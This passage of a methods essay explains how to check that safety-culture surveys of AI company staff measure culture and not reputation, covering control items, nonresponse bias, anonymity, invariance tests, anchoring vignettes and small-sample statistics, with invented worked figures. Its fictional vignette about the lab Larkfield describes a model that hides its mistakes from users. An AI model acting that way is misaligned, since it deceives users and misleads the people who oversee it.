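| Differ in both | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Equal reputation, different practice | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Equal practice, different reputation | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The first comparison, the usual one, can't distinguish the three questionnaires, but either of the other two comparisons can. The researcher would have to measure reputation separately, for example by asking outsiders, before the survey opens, to rate how careful each company is.

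Companies that differ in practice but not in reputation are hard to find. There are few frontier developers, and a large difference in practice tends to become public and change their reputations. Smaller AI companies may be more useful, because most people have no opinion about them. But their staff will still have heard how the company describes itself, and a questionnaire that works at a company of 80 people may not work at one of 5,000.

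Comparing teams within one company removes differences in company reputation, but teams also have their own reputations. For example, people, including the team's own members, expect an alignment team to care about safety.

### Questions that limit or reveal reputation

Reputation influences answers about specific events less than answers about general impressions. Researchers could ask staff, "In the past six months, did your team delay a release because a safety check was unfinished?" instead of having them rate whether managers would postpone a launch. The researchers can then compare the answers with release records and ask whether each respondent saw the delay or only heard about it.

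Such items also have drawbacks. A team that never delays a release may have ignored its safety checks or finished them all on time, so the researcher needs to know how often a delay was warranted. Many employees will have no relevant event to report. And a questionnaire made up entirely of such items would no longer measure safety climate, which is about perceptions. A sensible compromise is to include a few of these items and check whether they separate the companies in the same way as the rest of the questionnaire.

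The survey can also include a control item that reputation should affect but culture should not. A good candidate is "Other leading AI companies are less careful than mine", asked only of people who have never worked at another leading AI company. Most of them have little first-hand knowledge of other companies, so a large gap between the groups on this item would suggest that respondents are repeating what they have heard. The item on IT support in the comparison of teams is meant to detect general contentment instead.

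A gap on the control item can indicate contamination but can't measure how much there is, so it shouldn't be subtracted from the gap on the questionnaire. Suppose the mixed questionnaire in the table shows a gap of 0.60, half of which comes from culture. If reputation affects the control item twice as strongly as it affects the questionnaire, the control item will also show a gap of 0.60, and subtraction would leave nothing for culture.

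A variation on Staw's experiment would give a more direct estimate. Before the survey, a random half of the staff at each company would read a short, accurate article praising its safety record, and the other half would read one about its offices. If the first half then gave higher ratings for management's priorities, that would show that reputation can affect the answers. A null result would be less informative, because one article adds little to what staff have heard for years. The article should include only facts that staff already know, because new ones might give them a good reason to change their minds.

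### People who have worked at two companies

People who have worked at two developers can compare them using the same personal standard. Someone who rates generously or harshly will tend to do so for both companies, so the difference between their two ratings will be largely unaffected.

Jacob Coxon, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 and resigned from Anthropic in September, publicly compared the two companies. According to Financial Express (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said the stakes were "well-understood" at Anthropic, but that the company was locked in a race to get there first, believing that nobody else would act responsibly. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports the same contrast.

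Coxon was therefore not saying that Anthropic is simply the safer company. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Using the four kinds of items for comparing teams, he might rate Anthropic's staff higher on own commitment without rating its management higher on priorities. The contrast in understanding is not absolute either, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own call for "extreme caution" days before Coxon resigned.

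His account also shows how reputation can affect who moves. Financial Express reports that he joined Anthropic because he believed in its safety efforts, so he thought well of the company before he saw it from the inside. He presumably also had reasons for leaving OpenAI. Using his comparison to check labels taken from Mowshowitz would also be circular, because the two opinions are not independent. Mowshowitz credits Coxon with prompting more lab employees to speak out.

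A survey of many movers could partly solve this problem by including people who moved in each direction. Suppose people who moved from company D to company A rate A's culture 1.0 points higher than D's, and people who moved from A to D rate A's only 0.2 points higher. If everyone favours the company they chose by the same amount, that bias is 0.4 and the real difference is 0.6, since 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If all the movers had gone from D to A, the researcher would have reported a difference of 1.0.

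The assumption of equal bias may well be wrong. People who leave a company over safety probably resent it more than people who leave for higher pay, and they may make up more of the movers in one direction than in the other. The researcher should therefore ask why each person moved and report the results separately for each reason. Movers also know both companies' reputations, which could still account for part of the 0.6, and their memories of the first company may be years out of date. Surveying them before and after the move, as with people who change teams, would help, but both employers would have to cooperate.

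Employees have less choice in some job moves. When a large developer buys a start-up, most of the start-up's staff get a new employer they didn't pick for its reputation. They could rate both companies on the same items, although some may resent the buyer for the takeover.

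## Getting comparable answers from different teams and companies

A researcher can survey an AI company's staff through the company or contact them directly. The company can supply a full staff list, so the researcher knows how many people in each team received the questionnaire and how many replied. But employees may worry about who will read their answers, and a company that expects a bad result can refuse to take part. Contacting staff directly doesn't require the company's permission, but the researcher can't tell who saw the invitation and has to check that respondents work where they say they do.

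### An anonymous survey of frontier lab staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that promotes protections for AI employees, chose the second route. Its survey is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The core part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist for disclosing them. They mostly fall under the fourth kind of item in the team comparison, ease of raising concerns.

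AIWI tries to screen out outsiders in four ways. It recruits through particular routes, which give a first indication of who the respondents are. It looks for inconsistent patterns in how people move through the form. It asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. After data collection, it removes responses whose contradictions suggest bad faith.

These checks probably catch most pranksters, but a former employee or a contractor could still pass the trivia questions, and repeat responses are hard to spot without recording IP addresses or cookies. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" but says it monitors "metadata on survey completion". AIWI may mean only that it keeps no data that could identify a person, but a nervous employee who noticed both statements might well close the form.

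Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so people who fear that their employer, job and opinions together would identify them can leave out the employer and still take part. But the missing answers are unlikely to be random. Employees with the most serious complaints have the most reason to hide where they work, so a comparison based on those who named their employer would probably miss some of the harshest answers, especially from companies where people are most afraid.

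AIWI also promises not to compare or rank companies, and tells staff that making their employer look better or worse will therefore neither help nor hurt the company. This protects candour, because a published ranking would give employees with shares in the company a reason to flatter it and those with a grudge a reason to make it look worse. Managers might also encourage their happiest staff to take part.

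AIWI's promise also rules out using these answers for a company-level known-groups test, because the test compares companies. This would be true even if every respondent had named an employer. A researcher who wants such a test needs a new survey that tells staff about the comparison from the start. That survey could promise to publish only the gap between the two groups of companies and no company's own score, which would weaken the incentive to flatter but not remove it.

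Comparing teams would not break the promise, as long as enough respondents say what work they do. The researcher should calculate the gap between alignment and product staff within each company and then average the gaps. If most of the alignment respondents came from one company and most of the product respondents from another, pooling everyone would make a difference between companies look like a difference between teams.

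AIWI has said it will publish a report on the survey, but had not done so as of June 2026. It has separately published six cases from named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from frontier AI and other large technology companies. These accounts may suggest good questions, but they can't show how common the problems are, since they come only from people who spoke up.

### The survey behind the 82% figure

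*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Fifty-four percent said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

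The headline is about safety, but the question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. Someone who said nothing when a colleague exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy would count towards the 82%, as would someone who hid a worry about a dangerous model. The term "AI workers" is also broad and could include staff at the many firms that build products on other companies' models.

Without knowing how many people the agency surveyed, how it recruited them and how many of them worked at a frontier lab, we can't treat the 82% as evidence about frontier labs, let alone about how one lab differs from another.

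The agency's record is another reason to ask for the details. Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, reports that Movchan had pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists. The profile picture of one, "June Barton", still carried the watermark of a website that generates fake faces. The founder of the app she was promoting said he hadn't known about the practice. This reporting concerns how the agency approached journalists and doesn't show that the survey data are wrong.

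Even with a perfect sample, the question would be poor for comparing groups because, as reported, it sets no time limit. Suppose everyone has a 5% chance each month of keeping quiet about a concern. After one year, 46% will have done so at least once, and after three years, 84%. Two teams with identical cultures would differ by 38 percentage points if everyone in one had been there for a year and everyone in the other for three. Asking only about the past six months would largely solve this.

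### How silence changes the averages

Response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't in what it measures. This is a particular problem for safety culture surveys, because a bad culture can discourage critics from answering.

Suppose three companies each have 1,000 employees. Satisfied employees rate their company's safety culture at 4 and critical ones rate it at 3. At company A, both groups are equally willing to reply. At companies B and C, most of the critics are afraid to reply.

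| Company | Satisfied staff | Critical staff | Satisfied staff who reply | Critical staff who reply | True average | Survey average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 40% | 40% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 40% | 10% | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| C | 200 | 800 | 40% | 10% | 3.2 | 3.5 |

A and B have the same true average, but B appears 0.3 points better because its critics are afraid. C is really 0.3 points worse than A, but the survey shows no difference. If A were labelled safety-founded and C speed-founded, even a questionnaire that measured each respondent's view perfectly would fail its known-groups test.

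Willingness to reply probably varies among AI developers. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount that news broke in May 2024 that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce those terms, but staff who remember the episode may still hesitate to tell a stranger what they think of management.

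Meta's employees have a different reason for caution. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the company told staff it would track their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. An employee who expects the company to record every keystroke is unlikely to give critical survey answers on a work laptop. AIWI gives people on work devices a code to scan so that they can switch to a personal one. But over 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the tracking, so anger could also make critics there more eager to respond than their colleagues, which makes the direction of the bias hard to predict.

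Studies should at least report the response rate for each group. In the example, the rates are 40% at A, 25% at B and 16% at C, which should make a reader suspicious of the averages. The comparison of hospitals and naval aviation had similarly uneven response rates.

A researcher can then calculate how different the employees who didn't reply would have to be for the result to disappear. Suppose company B leads A by 0.3 points, and A's respondents are typical of its staff. B's lead disappears if the 750 people at B who didn't reply average 3.4, compared with 3.8 among the 250 who did. A gap of 0.4 is plausible, so the lead is weak evidence of a real difference. The result would be much more secure if those 750 people had to average 2.0 to erase it.

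Weighting the answers so that each grade and team counts in proportion to its size helps if some grades reply less than others. It won't correct the scores of the companies in the table if frightened critics reply less often than satisfied staff in the same jobs. Comparing people who answered immediately with those who needed two reminders is sometimes more useful, because the late group may resemble those who never answered. If scores fall with each reminder, the true average is probably lower than the measured one.

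### Anonymity in small teams

In small teams, describing respondents in more detail makes it harder to keep them anonymous. Suppose 18 members of a 30-person alignment team reply. Splitting them into three grades and three bands of tenure gives nine cells with an average of two people in each, and anyone on the team could probably work out who the only senior newcomer is.

Many staff surveys suppress results for groups of fewer than five or ten people, but this doesn't always keep individual answers private. If a company reports an average of 3.5 for a team of 12 and 3.6 for the 11 who aren't managers, both groups are large enough to report, but anyone can calculate the manager's score: 12 × 3.5 − 11 × 3.6 = 2.4.

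The researcher should therefore collect only the details needed to test the registered predictions, and in broad bands. Matching respondents closely on grade and joining date improves the comparison, but it identifies people in a small team. Using two grades and two bands of tenure would be safer, but the looser match would make a gap between teams harder to attribute to culture.

Keeping group labels separate from people's names also helps. An analyst who won't see the answers can sort staff into groups from work records, then give each group a pile of single-use codes to draw from at random. A code might show that a respondent is a senior member of the alignment group, but not which one. An outside body should hold the answers, and staff need to know exactly what their code reveals. The outside body must also apply the rules on group size, because a code doesn't protect someone who is alone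 in a category.

To follow people who change teams, researchers need to link each person's answers over time, which single-use codes don't allow. Respondents can instead create a private code from facts they will remember, such as the first letters of two relatives' names and the day of the month on which they were born. Some will get the code wrong the second time, and the researchers won't be able to link their answers.

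### Testing whether the items work alike

Even if everyone replies honestly, the same answer can mean different things in different groups. Tests of measurement invariance look for this by modelling each answer as:

answer = intercept + loading × view + error

The view is the respondent's underlying opinion, such as how seriously they think management takes safety. The loading is how much the answer changes when the view changes by one point. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose view is zero, the middle of the scale. The error is everything else that affects the answer.

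The first step is to check that the same items cluster together in every group. Alignment researchers may distinguish between whether managers listen and whether they act, so their answers form two clusters. Payroll staff, who rarely see either, may answer all the items from one general opinion of management. If so, the questionnaire measures different things in the two groups.

Next, the loadings must be the same across groups. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.6 for alignment staff and 0.2 for product staff. If both groups' views of management improve by one point, alignment staff's answers rise by 0.6 and product staff's by 0.2, so the same improvement looks three times as large among alignment staff.

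The third step requires equal intercepts, and averages can be compared only if all three steps hold. For example, a product engineer who reads the item "Senior managers would postpone a launch to finish safety work" may think of the small features the company launches every week, which are easy to postpone, while an alignment researcher thinks of a major new model. Suppose the loading is 0.6 in both groups, but the intercept is 3.6 for product staff and 3.2 for alignment staff. If both groups' view of management is 0.5, product staff will average 3.9 on the item and alignment staff 3.5, even though they think equally well of management.

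If this is the only faulty item on a four-item scale, the scale average would be off by 0.1. That is larger than the 0.06 gap in the Swiss home-care study's failed known-groups comparison.

The researcher fits the model to all groups at once, first requiring only the same structure, then equal loadings as well, then equal intercepts. If adding a requirement makes the model fit the answers much worse, that step has failed. By a common rule of thumb, a drop of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index is too much.

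What to do next depends on which step failed:

- Structure: don't compare the groups on this scale. Ask a few people in each group to explain aloud how they understood the items, then rewrite them.
- Loadings: if only a few items differ, drop them or let their loadings vary between groups. If most do, don't compare either averages or the effects of a change.
- Intercepts: if only a few items differ, let their intercepts vary and compare the groups on the rest. If most do, compare only relationships within each group, such as whether people who trust management also report more problems.

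The choice of items to drop can determine the result, so the researcher should register a rule for choosing them before seeing the scores. Kines and colleagues kept several such items in their Nordic questionnaire, and could have reported the differences between sites both with and without them.

These tests usually need at least a hundred respondents in each group. The six-lab example has enough, with 200 per company, but most alignment teams are too small. With 18 replies, the test would detect only the largest differences, so passing it would be weak evidence that answers are comparable. A researcher could combine alignment staff from several companies, or rely on interviews about how people understand the items.

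### Strict and lenient judges

Measurement invariance tests can also miss a problem that affects every item alike. Staff at a strict company may have learned to expect more, and so rate their employer more harshly than staff at a lax company rate theirs. David Robinson, for example, compared OpenAI with nuclear plants and busy airports. A colleague who saw the same events but compared OpenAI with other software companies could have given it a higher score.

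If the stricter group scores 0.3 lower on every item and the items have equal loadings, this looks the same in the statistical model as a less favourable view of management. The structure, loadings and intercepts all appear to match, and the lower scores show up as a real difference between the groups.

Gary King and colleagues described a remedy, anchoring vignettes, in a 2004 paper on comparing surveys across countries. Respondents rate a short fictional case on the same scale they use for themselves, which shows how strictly they apply the scale. In the paper's best-known example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, even though Mexico had competitive national elections and China didn't. The order reversed when the researchers compared people's answers about themselves with their ratings of fictional citizens. In effect, the answers passed a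 known-groups test only after rescaling.

For AI developers, a vignette could describe an invented lab:

> Larkfield is an AI company with 1,500 employees. A week before a launch, a tester finds that the new model sometimes hides its mistakes from users. Managers postpone the launch by three days, block the cases she found, and release the model without knowing the cause.

Everyone answers the question "How high a priority do senior managers give to safety?" about Larkfield and then about their own company, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ana, who works at a strict company, gives Larkfield 2 and her own company 3. Ben, who works at a laxer one, gives both Larkfield and his own company 4.

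Ana rates her own company 3 and Larkfield 2, while Ben rates both his company and Larkfield 4. Ben's company has the higher raw score, but subtracting each person's Larkfield rating gives +1 for Ana's company and 0 for Ben's, which reverses the order.

Subtraction assumes that the step from 2 to 3 means as much to Ana as the step from 4 to 5 does to Ben. King and colleagues' simplest method avoids this assumption by recording only whether people rate their own case below, level with or above the fictional one. The researcher could then compare the share of staff at each company who rate it above Larkfield. A single vignette is crude, because someone who gives both companies a 5 cannot rate their own higher. Three invented labs, ranging from careless to careful, give seven possible positions if respondents agree on the order of the labs. However, each lab adds reading time, so it makes sense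 to use vignettes for only one or two important items.

One of the method's two assumptions is that people apply the same standard to the fictional lab, Larkfield, as to their own. An employee who owns shares in their company may rate it leniently and Larkfield severely. The rescaling would also not remove contamination, because a company's good reputation can raise its staff's ratings of it without affecting their ratings of Larkfield.

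The other assumption is that everyone understands the vignette the same way. An alignment researcher may see a model that hides its mistakes as an early sign of deception, while a product engineer may see an ordinary bug. They would then be rating different situations, so the researcher's lower score would not be evidence of a stricter standard. Describing what the managers knew and did in more detail should reduce this problem, and trying the vignette on a few people from each team would show whether it remains.

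Researchers should also report the Larkfield ratings separately, because a high standard may itself be part of a good safety culture, and rescaling removes differences in standards from the comparison. Suppose alignment staff rate their own managers' priorities at 3.1 and product staff rate them at 3.8, as predicted. If alignment staff also rate Larkfield 0.7 points lower than product staff do, the two teams may see the same managers in the same way but disagree about what is good enough.

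## Analysing the scores and reading the result

In the invented six-company survey, the safety-founded companies A, B and C average 4.1, 3.9 and 3.7 out of 5, and the speed-founded companies D, E and F average 3.8, 3.6 and 3.5. Each company has 200 respondents, for a total of 1,200, and the safety-founded group averages 0.27 points higher, as predicted. The researcher must then work out whether chance could easily produce this gap and, if not, how much it supports the questionnaire.

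### Whether to average answers by group

Safety climate is a shared perception, so a team's average score describes its climate only if its members roughly agree. If half a team rates management's priorities at 1 and the other half at 5, the average is 3, which doesn't match any member's view.

The usual index of agreement, called rwg, compares the variance of a team's answers (the square of their standard deviation) with the variance of random answers:

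agreement = 1 − (variance of the team's answers ÷ variance of random answers)

If people chose among five options at random, the variance would be 2. A team whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 has a variance of 0.64, so its agreement is 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors*, a study of Swedish pharmacies, follows the common rule that a value above 0.70 justifies averaging, which this team would narrowly miss.

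In *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action*, a study of teams in high-risk work, agreement within teams about safety climate ranged from 0.19 to 0.92, and 38.8% of teams fell below the 0.70 cutoff. The central pattern held when the researchers repeated their main analysis with only the 191 teams that had high agreement on all measures. Researchers at AI companies could run the same check, but they should keep divided teams in the main analysis. A team that is split over whether managers care about safety may have a weak culture, and leaving it out would hide that.

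The index also has a flaw, which *Managers’ Micro-Communities Matter* describes. The index assumes that people without a shared view would use every point on the scale equally often, but many people favour the top of the scale because it looks better. Suppose nervous employees choose at random between 4 and 5. Their answers have a variance of 0.25, so the index gives an agreement of 0.88, even though the employees share only their caution. An alternative index, awg, uses the largest variance possible at the team's average as its benchmark, and gives 0.71.

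Agreement describes a single team. The intraclass correlation (ICC) describes how much groups differ from one another:

ICC = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups)

An intraclass correlation of 0 means that knowing which team people belong to doesn't help predict their answers, and 1 means that everyone on a team gives the same answer. *The role of collective affective commitment*, a study of nurses, gives 0.05 to 0.20 as the typical range.

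Sorra and Dyer (2010), in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, analysed answers from 50,513 staff at 331 American hospitals. The average ICC of the items was 0.10 for hospital units and 0.05 for whole hospitals. These are reasonable starting guesses for AI teams and companies, but the true values could be quite different.

The ICC also depends on what the items are about. Deilkås and Hofoss (2010), in *Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards*, surveyed clinical staff at one Norwegian hospital. Differences between wards and departments accounted for 21% of the variance in opinions of unit management but only 7% in opinions of hospital management, probably because all staff were rating the same senior managers. At an AI developer, teams' ratings should likewise differ less for senior management's priorities than for their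 own team's practice.

The ICC and the number of respondents together determine how reliable a team's average is:

reliability = n × ICC ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

For a team of 20 with an ICC of 0.10, this gives 2 ÷ 2.9 = 0.69. If the researcher surveyed a different 20 people from every team, the new team averages would correlate with the original ones at about 0.69. That is high enough to compare groups of teams but too low to rank individual teams. Reaching 0.80 would take 36 respondents per team. Reliability is lower for smaller teams. *Joint problem-solving orientation, mutual value recognition, and performance in fluid teamwork environments* reports a reliability of 0.57 for a scale with the same ICC, which implies about 12 respondents per group.

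### Why 1,200 answers are worth about 110

With 200 respondents per company and an ICC of 0.05, each company's average has a reliability of 0.91. The survey therefore describes the six companies well, but six companies are a small sample for a claim about two kinds of company. People at the same company share managers, launches and office gossip, so their answers are not fully independent.

The design effect expresses how much this repetition costs:

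design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC = 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95

Dividing 1,200 by 10.95 gives about 110, so for comparing the two kinds of company, the survey is worth about as much as 110 answers from people who all work at different companies. Surveying 2,000 people at each company instead of 200 would raise this only to 119, and no number of respondents from these companies could raise it above 120. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which everyone in a group is identical and measuring more than one of them adds no information.

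The gap is 0.27, with a margin of error of about 0.30 after accounting for the design effect, so it is not clearly different from zero. Ignoring the design effect would shrink the margin to about 0.09 and make the evidence for a gap look overwhelming.

Even 0.30 is too narrow, because the usual margin of error assumes a large number of groups. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends a correction whenever there are fewer than about 40. The simplest approach is to run a t-test on the six company averages, which allows for the small number of companies. The gap is then 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.67.

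### Exact tests with six companies

An exact test avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution by asking how often the gap would be this large if the labels meant nothing. Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, develops a version that he finds works well with as few as three groups on each side. The procedure is:

1. Calculate the gap under the real labels.
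2. Reassign the labels in every possible way, keeping three companies of each kind, and calculate the gap each time.
3. Count the arrangements with a gap at least as large as the real one, and divide by the total number of arrangements.

There are 20 ways to assign three of the six companies to the safety group. Apart from the real assignment, only the one that puts A, B and D in the safety group gives a gap of at least 0.27 (its gap is 0.33). The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

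With three companies in each group, the smallest possible p-value, from a perfect separation, is 1/20, or 0.05. With two companies against four, it is 1/15, or 0.067, so a researcher who requires 0.05 should know before sending out the survey that no result can reach it. With four companies in each group, it is 1/70, or about 0.014.

A good questionnaire can easily miss such a strict target. Even if the true gap between safety-founded companies and the others were large, at twice the standard deviation of company averages within each group, the safety-founded companies would take all three top places only about 62% of the time.

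*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, explains that the test is exact only if the rearranged gaps follow the same distribution as the real one when the labels make no difference. This condition can fail if one kind of company varies much more than the other. Hagemann's *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) offers an adjusted test for groups that vary unequally, but it needs at least four groups on each side to work well. When the two sides have unequal numbers of companies, Hagemann generally rescales each rearranged gap to allow for the spread within its groups.

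Hagemann also assumes that the groups are independent, which is doubtful for AI developers that hire one another's staff. A small p-value would make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but because the companies were not randomly assigned a founding purpose, their age or size could still explain it.

### Comparing teams within companies

The same survey provides more information for comparisons between teams. Suppose the 1,200 respondents formed 60 teams of 20, with an ICC of 0.10. The design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.10 = 2.9, and the answers would be worth about 414 independent ones for comparing kinds of team. As a general rule for trials, Hemming and Taljaard state that adding groups increases statistical power more than adding the same number of people to existing groups.

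It is better still to compare alignment and product teams at the same company. Anything that affects both teams equally, such as the company's reputation or its pay, cancels out of the difference between them. In the invented survey, the product team rates management's priorities higher than the alignment team by the following amounts:

| Company | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
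| Product minus alignment | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The average gap is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.62. For an exact test, the researcher recalculates the average gap for every combination of swapping or keeping the two team labels within each company. *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) describes this method for randomised trials, where a study with G pairs has 2^G arrangements, so six pairs have 64. Only two of these give an average gap of 0.33 or more, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03, even though company F's gap was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The comparison between companies would not have reached significance if even one company had been out of the predicted order.

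A large developer might have ten matched pairs of teams, which would give 1,024 arrangements, enough for a convincing test at that developer. The result would not support a claim about AI companies in general, because if that developer's product managers are unusually optimistic, all ten gaps will reflect their optimism.

### A multilevel model

A multilevel model analyses people, teams and companies together. In words, each person's score is an overall average, plus an amount for the kind of company, plus an amount for the kind of team, plus whatever is peculiar to that company, that team and that person. In symbols, for person i in team j at company k:

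yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βSₖ + γAⱼₖ + cₖ + tⱼₖ + eᵢⱼₖ

- S is 1 for a safety-founded company and 0 for a speed-founded one, so β is the gap between the two kinds of company.
- A is 1 for an alignment team and 0 for a product team, so γ is the gap between the two kinds of team.
- c, t and e are the deviations of the company, the team and the person. The model estimates how much each of them varies.

The variances of c, t and e show how much scores vary at each level. Deilkås and Hofoss fitted such a model without any labels and found that 85.7% of the variance in safety climate was between individuals, 9.0% between wards and 5.2% between departments. Two colleagues on the same ward also share a department, so their ICC is the sum of the ward and department shares, about 0.14.

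The researcher should fit a separate model for each kind of item, because γ is expected to be positive for own commitment and negative for management's priorities. Each model should also let the team gap vary by company. The gaps in the table range from −0.1 to 0.7, and using a single gap for all companies would make the interval for γ too narrow.

*Pathway to Excellence Designation, Nurse Work Environment, and Hospital Quality and Safety* uses such a model with more organisations, comparing hospitals that hold a designation for supportive nursing workplaces with hospitals that do not. Safety climate was 0.51 higher at the designated hospitals, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.99, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

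With six companies, the estimate of β is fragile. The model estimates the variation between companies from only three of each kind, and if that estimate happens to be close to zero, the interval for β will be far too narrow. Hemming and Taljaard say that models of this sort don't work well with fewer than about 40 groups unless the researcher applies a small-sample correction, such as the Kenward–Roger method. The exact test and the t-test on company averages are safer for claims about companies, and the model is more useful for teams.

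The researcher also has to decide whether the claim is about the typical company or the typical employee. Averaging the company averages gives a start-up of 80 people as much weight as a developer of 5,000. That suits a test of whether founders have a lasting effect, because each company is one case. A regulator who wants to know what most AI staff experience would weight the companies by size, but one very large company could then determine the result.

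### What to report

A p-value alone doesn't show how large a gap is or how much the groups overlap. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap of 0.27 is about a third of a standard deviation, and a randomly chosen employee of a safety-founded company would outscore one from a speed-founded company about 59% of the time. The founding label is therefore a weak predictor of an individual's score.

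Averages can also hide a discontented minority. A team in which half the people answer 3 and half answer 4 averages 3.5, and so does a team in which a quarter answer 2 and the rest answer 4. *Patient safety climate profiles across time*, a Swiss hospital study, reports averages together with agreement, a chart of the answers, and the share of people scoring 2 or less. It treats a share above 10% as inconsistent with an optimal safety climate. The second team's share is 25%, so it would exceed that threshold despite having the same average as the first.

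The report should then go through every registered prediction, including those that failed. Using invented results again:

| Prediction | Result and 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment at least 0.3 above product on own commitment | 0.55 (0.35 to 0.75) | Confirmed |
| Alignment at least 0.3 below product on management's priorities | −0.33 (−0.62 to −0.05) | Right direction, size uncertain |
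| Alignment and security within 0.3 on management's priorities | 0.10 (−0.25 to 0.45) | Undecided |
| Alignment and product within 0.3 on IT support | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.25) | Confirmed |
| Safety-founded companies above speed-founded ones | 0.27 (−0.14 to 0.67) | Undecided |

The number of correct signs is a useful summary if the researcher compares it with what guessing would produce. Someone who guessed eight signs by tossing a coin would get at least six right about 14% of the time. The chance is higher when the predictions tend to succeed or fail together, as they will if the same people answer all the items.

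Cronbach and Meehl warn that rejecting the hypothesis of no difference does not complete validation. They want researchers to say how valid a test is, for which interpretation, and why they think so. From the results above, it is fair to say that the questionnaire distinguishes teams by their own commitment, probably distinguishes them by their view of management, and has not been shown to distinguish companies.

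### How much a pass is worth

A pass is evidence for the questionnaire only to the extent that a bad questionnaire would have failed. Suppose the researcher thinks it equally likely that the questionnaire is valid and that it measures only reputation. A valid questionnaire would pass the usual comparison of safety-founded and speed-founded companies with probability 0.8. A reputation-only one would pass with probability 0.7, since the companies also differ in reputation. After a pass, the probability that the questionnaire is valid is:

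0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%

The researcher has gone to the trouble of surveying 1,200 people and is barely better informed than before.

Now suppose the researcher compares companies that have equal reputations but differ in how often they postpone launches for safety reasons. A valid questionnaire might have only a 0.6 probability of passing, because companies with the same reputation probably differ less in practice. But a questionnaire that measures only reputation would pass only by luck, with a probability of perhaps 0.05. A pass now raises the probability that the questionnaire is valid to 0.6 ÷ 0.65, or 92%.

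| Comparison | Valid questionnaire passes | Reputation-only questionnaire passes | Probability valid after a pass | Probability valid after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% | 40% |
| Equal reputation | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% | 30% |

The pass probabilities are judgments, so the researcher should write them down before the survey and show how much the conclusion depends on them. If staff had heard things about their company that the outside reputation ratings missed, a questionnaire that measures only reputation might pass the equal-reputation comparison with probability 0.2. A pass would then raise the probability of validity from 50% to 75%. A sceptic who kept the original figure of 0.05 but began at 20% would also end at 75%.

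The calculation also covers only two possibilities. A questionnaire that measured contentment at work might pass the equal-reputation comparison too, if companies that postpone launches are also more pleasant places to work. The item on IT support tests that explanation, but other explanations need their own comparisons. Cronbach and Meehl argue that successful predictions about very different things are stronger evidence than the same number of similar ones, because it is harder to find another explanation that fits them all.

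### When the gap is missing or reversed

Many apparent null results are just imprecise estimates. The interval from −0.14 to 0.67 includes zero, but also a gap larger than most researchers would have predicted. If the researcher registered 0.3 as the smallest gap that matters, an interval from −0.10 to 0.20 would be evidence against the prediction. If the interval includes zero but extends well above 0.3, the researcher needs data from more companies or teams before there is a null result to explain.

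If the null is real, the fault may lie in the questionnaire, the theory or the labels. The researcher can look for evidence about each:

| Possible fault | What would point to it | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | It also misses differences that hardly anyone doubts, such as alignment staff's greater commitment | Repeat the invariance tests, ask staff to explain how they understood the items, and compare response rates |
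| Theory | The questionnaire has passed other tests, and records of postponed launches show no difference between the groups either | Measure the same groups with a different instrument, then test a revised theory on new groups |
| Labels | The coders disagreed, or the gap appears under another registered labelling | Check the labels against project records or archived documents, without looking at the scores |

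If a predicted gap does not appear, the confidence registered for that prediction determines whether to suspect the questionnaire or the theory first. A missing gap on own commitment casts most doubt on the questionnaire, while a missing gap between the two kinds of company could easily mean the theory is wrong.

Wrong labels are a less likely cause of a reversed gap, because they usually shrink a gap without reversing it. The first things to check are whether staff at the safety-founded companies judge by stricter standards, which anchoring vignettes can reveal, and whether critics at the speed-founded companies were too frightened to reply. If neither explains the reversal, the speed-founded companies may really have the better safety climate, and the comparison is a real test only if the researcher is willing to accept that conclusion.

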